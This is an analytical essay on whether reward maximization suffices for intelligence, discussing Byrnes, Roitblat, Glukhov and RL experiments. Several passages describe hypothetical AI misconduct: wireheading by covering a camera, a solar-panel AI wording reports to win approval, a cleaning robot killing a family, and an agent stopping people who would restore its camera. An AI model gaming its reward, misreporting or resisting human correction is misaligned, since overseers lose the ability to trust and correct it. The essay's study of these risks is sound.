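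Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented operations on strings of letters that the model couldn't have seen in pretraining, and taught it each one separately. They then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. The model then handled longer chains than it had trained on, while a model trained to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did much worse. Reward taught the model to combine skills, a modest version of a baker combining kneading and baking, but this depended on the model already knowing the individual operations.

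If the starting model occasionally succeeds, training on reward can make it succeed reliably and combine shorter skills into longer ones. If it never succeeds, somebody usually has to supply easier problems or intermediate rewards. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that their model improved on hard mathematics problems only once it got partial credit. How far reward can improve a model when training is long and the problems get harder gradually is still unsettled. Most of the published comparisons use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The strongest models of late 2026 are far larger and have had much more reward training, so these comparisons can't establish their limits. All of the comparisons also start from models trained on human text, so none tests whether reward could have produced the knowledge in the base model.

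## Whether needing shortcuts refutes the claim that reward is enough

The most capable agents so far have all had help. AlphaGo Zero knew the rules of Go, DreamerV3 got points for twelve items on the way to a diamond, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model trained on trillions of tokens of text. A simple argument turns this against Silver and colleagues:

1. If reward is enough for intelligence, a capable agent needs nothing else.
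2. Capable agents need hierarchy or prior knowledge.
3. Therefore reward is not enough.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must also reject a premise. Whether the premises are true depends on what "enough" and "need" mean.

### What the simple argument refutes

The reward-is-enough hypothesis explains what an agent's abilities are for. The first premise treats it as a claim about what an agent must be built from, so the argument fails against the hypothesis. A robot given a ready-made hierarchy and knowledge of recipes still uses them to collect reward. Similarly, wanting good bread may be enough to explain everything a baker does in the kitchen, even though the baker also needs flour to make a loaf.

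The first premise is closer to the truth when the argument is aimed at the learning conjecture. If every powerful agent stalls until a person writes out its subgoals, that counts heavily against the conjecture. The second premise matters more here, because an agent might need hierarchy only in the sense that it does poorly without subgoals. That is no problem for the conjecture if the agent can find the subgoals itself.

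The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Flat agents with good exploration matched hierarchical agents on most of Nachum and colleagues' tasks, but no flat method came close to mastering all of Park and colleagues' much longer tasks. No agent described so far has obtained a diamond in Minecraft when rewarded only for the diamond. The premise is therefore roughly true of current agents on hard tasks, but unproven as a general law.

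Failures with current algorithms are also weak evidence about algorithms that nobody has found yet. *What's Next if Reward is Enough* (2023) notes that the hypothesis does not specify which algorithm an agent should use, what its reward should look like or how it can generalize quickly to new tasks. Course slides from McGill University call maximizing reward efficiently "our challenge as RL researchers". Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 50 percent chance of being true, and thinks that agents had an 80 percent chance of still needing help today if it is true and were certain to need help if it is false. Seeing that agents do need help should lower this person's confidence in the hypothesis from 50 percent to about 44.

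Silver and Sutton explain the slow progress in a passage quoted in the comments on *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). They write that strong priors from human data reduced the reliance on exploration, and that reasoning in human terms lessened the need for long-term planning. On this account, researchers neglected the general methods because the shortcuts worked so well. That may be right, but a defender of the general methods would say the same thing if those methods didn't work.

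The simple argument does little to refute "The Bitter Lesson", which would be wrong only if hand-built structure kept its advantage as computing power grew. The strict programme is the most vulnerable to the argument, because it includes the claim that an agent can do without human data. But it excludes only human data, so its engineers may still give an agent two levels of policy.

The table shows whether each claim would suffer if capable agents turned out to need a particular addition.

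| What capable agents need | Hypothesis | Learning conjecture | "The Bitter Lesson" | No-human-data programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals that a person writes for each task | No | Yes | Yes, if the need lasts | Yes |
| Subgoals that they find for themselves | No | No | No | No |
| A general design, such as two levels of policy | No | Slightly | Slightly | No |
| Pretraining on human data | No | Somewhat | Disputed | Yes |
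| Knowledge from an earlier search for reward | No | Only if the search doesn't count as learning | No | No, if the search used no human data |

None of the rows refutes the hypothesis. That should worry its defenders a little, because a claim that no addition could count against may have little content.

### The songbird and the spider

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, made a better argument in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) than the objection that agents need a head start. He argued that some parts of a capable agent should learn from a different signal, and that others should not learn from reward at all.

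Byrnes asks the reader to design a songbird's brain, which already has a circuit that judges how good a song sounds. The bird has to learn how to sing and how to divide its day between practice and foraging. Suppose song quality runs from 0 to 10, a beginner's song scores 2, and an hour of foraging gives a reward of 5. If the reward for an hour of singing equals the quality of the song, the beginner gets less reward from practising than from foraging, and stops practising. If the reward is 10 minus the quality, the beginner gets 8 and keeps practising, but it learns to sing badly because bad notes now bring more reward than good ones.

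Rewarding improvement doesn't work either. A bird that improves by a hundredth of a point an hour would get almost no reward for practising, even though it badly needs to keep practising. A reward tied to the thought "I want to sing well" might work, but Byrnes doubts that most birds can have such a thought, and even if they could, genes would have no practical way to locate it in the brain. The solution is to send two reward signals. The part of the brain that controls the notes gets more reward when the song sounds better, and the part that plans the day gets more reward for practising when the song sounds worse.

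Real songbirds do have separate signals. *Actor-critic reinforcement learning in the songbird* (Chen and Goldberg, 2020) describes how a singing bird's dopamine neurons become active when it unexpectedly hits the right note, much as a thirsty monkey's do when it gets unexpected juice. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* (Murdoch, Chen and Goldberg, 2018) tests whether birds learn what to sing and where to go from the same events. Short bursts of noise taught birds to avoid the syllables that triggered the noise, but made them more likely to visit the places where they heard it. Flashing lights drove birds away from places but didn't change their songs. So one event can discourage one behaviour and encourage another in the same animal. The experiment doesn't show that a single signal would have failed.

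Byrnes's next example is Ned, who goes camping, wakes to a scuttling sound and opens his eyes to see a huge spider running towards him. Suppose Ned's whole brain follows one rule: after a bad experience, change every connection in whatever way makes that experience less likely. Ned becomes less keen on camping, which is what the designer wanted. He also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to classify a dark moving shape as a spider.

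Perception therefore has to learn mostly from something other than reward. If it learns by predicting what comes next, it will correct Ned when he mistakes a spider for a shadow, even if he would prefer a shadow. For the same reason, Byrnes thinks the brain regions that calculate the main reward do little or no learning. If they learned to maximize a signal they produce themselves, they could turn it up.

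This argument depends on where the reward comes from. DQN learned to see from game scores alone, and it had no incentive to overlook enemies, because the game calculated the score and overlooking an enemy still lost it points. An animal gets no score from outside, so its brain has to judge from its own senses how well things are going. Failing to see the spider therefore removes the bad signal, at least until the spider bites. A kitchen robot that measures cleanliness with its own camera has the same problem, because it can get a perfect score by covering the lens.

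Byrnes applies the lesson to a future AI that designs solar panels and reports on its work to people. If a single reward for better panels trains both the designing and the reporting, the AI may choose its words to get its designs approved. Byrnes would train the reporting with a separate reward for clear and honest communication.

The essay ends by arguing that Silver and colleagues' claim is either something everybody already knew or mostly wrong. Everybody knew that evolution maximized reproductive success and produced intelligence. The claim is mostly wrong if it means that an animal acquires its abilities within its own lifetime from one reward signal, since brains also learn by prediction and contain circuits that hardly learn at all. Byrnes thinks the same distinction applies to machines, where reward may train the running program directly or only guide an outer search for a good program.

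Silver and colleagues did separate the two processes, though briefly and late in their paper. They suggest that evolution may explain a baby's brain, and that learning from an internal reward may explain how it develops into an adult's. They let an agent learn from predictions as well as reward. Byrnes anticipates and accepts the reply that an agent with many learning processes is just a more sophisticated reinforcement learner, but complains that the paper gives a different impression. The paper's wording is easier to defend than Byrnes allows. But allowing an agent to learn from predictions is different from saying that it must shield some of its parts from reward, a need the paper doesn't discuss.

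### Evolution's shortcut, and agents that tamper with their reward

A reader of the essay replied that the bird's two signals are only a shortcut that evolution took, and that an agent with enough time and computing power could manage with only a reward for good singing. Such an agent might earn 1 unit of reward in its first minute of singing and 2 in its second. A few more units would hardly justify continuing, but it would be worth finding out whether the trend could eventually lead to a million units a minute.

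The arithmetic partly supports the reader. Suppose the beginner's song earns a reward of 2 an hour for the first hundred hours of practice and 9 an hour permanently after that. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 an hour, the return is about 456 from practising and 500 from foraging, so the bird forages. If γ is 0.999, the return is about 8,300 from practising and 5,000 from foraging, so a patient bird that can foresee its own improvement needs no second signal. But a young bird that has never gotten better at anything has little reason to expect improvement. The same reward would also keep an expert singing for 9 an hour until it starved, unless the designer made food worth more to a hungry bird.

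The reader made a similar argument about Ned. An agent that starts from nothing might at first respond to threats by changing how it sees them, but reward gives it an incentive to discover that changing its behaviour works better. If it never discovers this, the problem is the learning algorithm, not the reward.

Byrnes answered that experience can't correct Ned if his reward depends on what he believes he sees, because closing his eyes then improves his reward. AI researchers use the term "wireheading" for an agent taking control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. Reward can't teach an agent that wireheading is bad, because wireheading brings a very high reward. The designer has to prevent it some other way, such as by choosing a suitable architecture.

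Byrnes also conceded that, in principle, some reward signal could probably give an agent any motivation it is capable of having. But people may be unable to calculate that signal, since it might depend on exactly what the agent is thinking at the time. The reader then withdrew most of the original objection, which had assumed a perfect reward from an outside oracle, when the point of the examples was that nobody has one. By the end, the two largely agreed that a perfect reward may be enough in principle, but that real rewards will be imperfect and a single one may well not be enough.

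That outcome weakens the hypothesis as advice to engineers but does not refute it as a claim about what is possible. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, a robotics researcher at Google, disputed even this limited criticism in a blog post replying to Byrnes, titled "Reward is not not enough".

### What Byrnes has said since

*Reward Function Design*, a later post by Byrnes, gives a version of the spider example that doesn't need a far-fetched learning rule. Genes can build a detector that responds to a spider in plain view, but not one that responds to a spider Ned merely knows is under the bed. If only the visible spider triggers the bad signal, Ned can close his eyes and feel better, and over time he will learn that hidden spiders are fine. Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to predict the detector's response from whatever Ned is thinking about, and that this prediction can also trigger the bad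 signal. Reward still teaches Ned to avoid spiders, but the brain needs separate, predictive learning to work out what the reward should be.

The same post complicates the claim about wireheading. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug even though taking it would be rewarding, so an agent can learn to avoid a source of high reward before trying it. Some alcoholics also take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, to bring their own reward into line with what they have come to value. These examples support reward learning, since these people's values came partly from earlier rewards. But they offer a designer little reassurance, because the designer can't predict which rewards an agent will decide to change.

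In the 2025 post on "The Era of Experience", Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will have more in common with MuZero, a reinforcement learning system, than with language models, but strongly disagrees with their view that they know how to make it safe. In the comments, Byrnes says that nobody has yet invented algorithms that can carry out long plans after learning from sparse rewards and fairly little data. Humans are evidence that such algorithms exist, because a person learns within one lifetime, in the real world, with a modest amount of computation.

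This evidence favours the learning conjecture only if we ignore how elaborate human rewards are. According to an article in the magazine Asterisk, evolution couldn't rely on rewarding survival and reproduction, because an animal that had to learn from those would die before it learned anything. Animals find food, warmth, play and exploration rewarding, and each species also has rewards of its own. Beavers, for example, may get a reward for picking up sticks. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different parts of its learning centre. An infant rewarded only for round pebbles might learn much less in a lifetime than one with the usual human rewards.

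### Whether anything could refute the hypothesis

Silver and colleagues can account for nearly all of this by counting evolved drives as part of the reward, innate knowledge as part of the agent, and the circuits that calculate reward as part of the environment, which they define very broadly. Each of these choices is reasonable, but together they raise the suspicion that the hypothesis would fit any intelligent creature.

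The psychologist and AI researcher Herbert Roitblat argues in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that the paper's reasoning is circular. He reduces it to three propositions: maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures success in achieving goals. Together, they imply that success at achieving goals produces the ability to achieve goals. Roitblat compares this to the student in Molière's play who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

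The charge of circularity is fair against the broadest statement of the hypothesis, which concerns general intelligence, but much less fair against the claims about particular abilities. Nobody defines memory as whatever helps a squirrel eat, so the claim that a squirrel needs memory to keep its hunger down could have been false. Biologists faced a similar complaint about "the survival of the fittest", which sounds circular if the fittest are whichever animals survive. They answer it by explaining particular traits, such as why Arctic foxes are white.

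Biologists also know that this kind of explanation is easy to abuse. Roitblat borrows an example from Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who described the decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's Cathedral in Venice. Any building with such arches has these spaces, and artists made use of them, but a visitor might think that the architect designed the arches to make room for the decoration. Some human abilities may also be by-products. Perhaps a talent for number theory never brought our ancestors any reward, but came from other abilities that did. A defender could reply that a by-product of useful abilities still fits the hypothesis, but if every useless ability counts as a by-product of a useful one, no ability could be a counterexample to the claim about "all intelligence".

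Roitblat's other main objection is that reward can select among behaviours but can't create them. A mouse thrown into a cave won't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. AlphaZero never had to learn that players take turns or that it may not stack the stones, because its designers had built that in. Roitblat says there is no evidence that it could learn even Monopoly. This is a good reason not to call AlphaZero a blank slate, but selection can produce something new if it has small pieces to work with and enough rounds to combine them. Bats got their sonar from variation and natural selection, and Oh and colleagues' search for higher reward found a learning rule that no engineer had written.

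A reader of Roitblat's article offered what may be the best defence of the claim. Silver and colleagues never said that a brain is blank at birth. On this reading, their point is that survival and reproduction also shaped the inherited mechanisms, starting from very simple ones such as an amoeba's avoidance of harm. The same reader had a different objection, that people learn a great deal without any reward, just by being exposed to a predictable world, and that reward mainly determines whether they use what they have learned. Pretraining fits this well. A language model learns to continue both proofs and bad jokes by predicting text, and later training with reward makes it favour the proofs.

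Glukhov (2022), in a paper also titled *Reward is not enough*, criticises the kitchen robot example. Silver and colleagues think that a reward for cleanliness would lead the robot to perceive dishes, remember where they go and persuade children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that the reward might equally lead the robot to keep the kitchen clean permanently by destroying the dishes, the pets and the family. To prevent this, Glukhov argues, people have to tell the robot beforehand what it must not do, since it can't learn not to kill by trial and error. If defenders put these prohibitions into the reward or the robot's innate knowledge, Glukhov says, they have given up the idea of a single simple reward.

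Glukhov's point is a decisive objection to building such a robot, but it does not refute the hypothesis that reward is enough. To outwit a family and permanently remove every source of mess, a robot would need perception, planning and considerable social intelligence. Silver and colleagues predict that simple rewards make agents capable, and a capable agent can still behave terribly. Glukhov's point does count against anyone who infers that a simple reward would also be a suitable one.

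Glukhov also argues that reward can at best improve what exists. Evolution might arrive at sending a signal several times to guard against errors, because each extra repetition helps a little. It would not arrive at block codes, which protect a large amount of data with a short summary that can be used to repair damage, because these are inventions and only people invent. But it is hard to separate improving from inventing, since evolution produced the people who invented block codes. Glukhov responds by denying that evolution maximizes anything. On this view, much genetic change is neutral, and evolution explores possibilities without a goal. This is a serious objection to treating reproductive success as a reward, but it is weaker for traits with an obvious advantage, such as the gazelle's flight from lions.

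None of these critics shows that the hypothesis is completely empty. Its strong version makes the testable prediction that many different simple rewards will produce similar abilities. Researchers could put equally powerful agents into one rich environment, reward some for collecting pebbles, others for staying warm and others for saving energy, and see whether all of them learned to plan and communicate. If only agents with carefully designed rewards learned these abilities, the strong version would be false. The elaborate rewards of real animals are slight evidence against it, although they may only make learning faster.

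The claim that reward is enough would also be false if the best way to collect reward in a rich environment were easy. The obvious candidate is wireheading, where an agent might, for example, set its own reward to the maximum by covering a camera and then have no further use for language or tools. But people would probably uncover the camera, and the agent might need all the abilities on the list to stop them permanently.

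An example of innate knowledge can't refute the hypothesis, because even a robot that learned nothing would fit it if its built-in abilities brought it reward. Finding out whether reward can produce abilities requires testing the learning conjecture instead, and deciding what counts as help.

### An agent with hand-written subgoals

A robot might learn nothing when its only reward is for a finished loaf, then become an excellent baker once it has a list of subgoals, such as a risen dough and a hot oven, with a reward for each.

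A critic would say that the designer did the hard part, because dividing a problem into manageable stages is a large part of intelligence. People often also revise the list after writing it. *The Reward Problem* quotes the developers of a racing agent, described in 2022, who rewarded it for progress around the track and penalized it for leaving the track or hitting walls. They watched how it drove and changed the reward during the project, because progress alone wasn't enough incentive to win. If an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it. The developers were arguably part of the system that solved the racing problem.

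A defender would say that the list specified what the robot should achieve, not how. Nobody explained how to fold dough, just as nobody showed DreamerV3 how to make a furnace. The racing agent's habit of following wasn't a failure to learn either, because following earned the reward it was given. Its developers wanted it to win but had rewarded it for progress. Rewarding only victory would have matched their goal, but that reward would have been too sparse to get a beginner driving fast.

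Both descriptions are accurate, but a second task would help to choose between them. Engineers could ask the robot to make cheese and reward it only for the finished cheese. If it works out on its own that it should first get a firm curd, then the bread list was temporary help, like a teacher's, and doesn't count against the learning conjecture. If engineers have to write a new list for cheese and another for beer, the robot hasn't acquired from reward an ability it would constantly need in a rich environment. Most of the agents with hand-written subgoals described so far have not been tested on a second task in this way, so for now they are only weak evidence against the learning conjecture.

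### An agent that inherits what reward produced

A different robot already knows how to knead and to avoid hot ovens when it starts work. This knowledge came from a search over many simulated robots, not from a person. A program kept the designs that baked the most bread in their lifetimes and varied them to make the next generation.

This looks like a clear success for reward, since everything the robot knows ultimately comes from it. The search can even solve the problem that Byrnes says reward can't solve within a lifetime. A robot that covers its camera may rate its own performance highly, but it bakes no bread, so the search discards it. After enough generations, the survivors will tend to have designs that keep their desires from distorting their perception. A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post suggests that evolution did something similar, by shaping the brain's connections and learning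 rules to avoid the most damaging kinds of reward hacking. This works only if the robots can't fake the bread count, because otherwise the search would favour the robots that faked it best.

Byrnes would call the success trivial, because we already knew that an outer search can produce intelligence, since evolution produced ours. The setup also involves more than one reward. The search maximizes bread, while each robot learns from whatever internal signals the search has given it, perhaps including one for warmth and another for the smell of yeast. The success therefore doesn't support "reward is enough" if that means one simple signal can train one agent from scratch.

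The amount of computation the search needs matters too. Another commenter on the same post estimated that evolution used at least 10⁴² operations, far beyond what any computer can do. Byrnes replied that a human lifetime is the better comparison, and it takes much less computation. But a newborn already has drives and brain circuits that evolution found. An engineer who wants to run only the lifetime has to get those from somewhere, and the source that takes the least computation is usually people, through their designs or their data. The inheritance case supports the learning conjecture if the outer search counts as part of the learning and somebody has enough computing power to run it. If learning means what a single agent does in its own lifetime, the inherited knowledge is one more thing that the agent didn't learn from its own reward.
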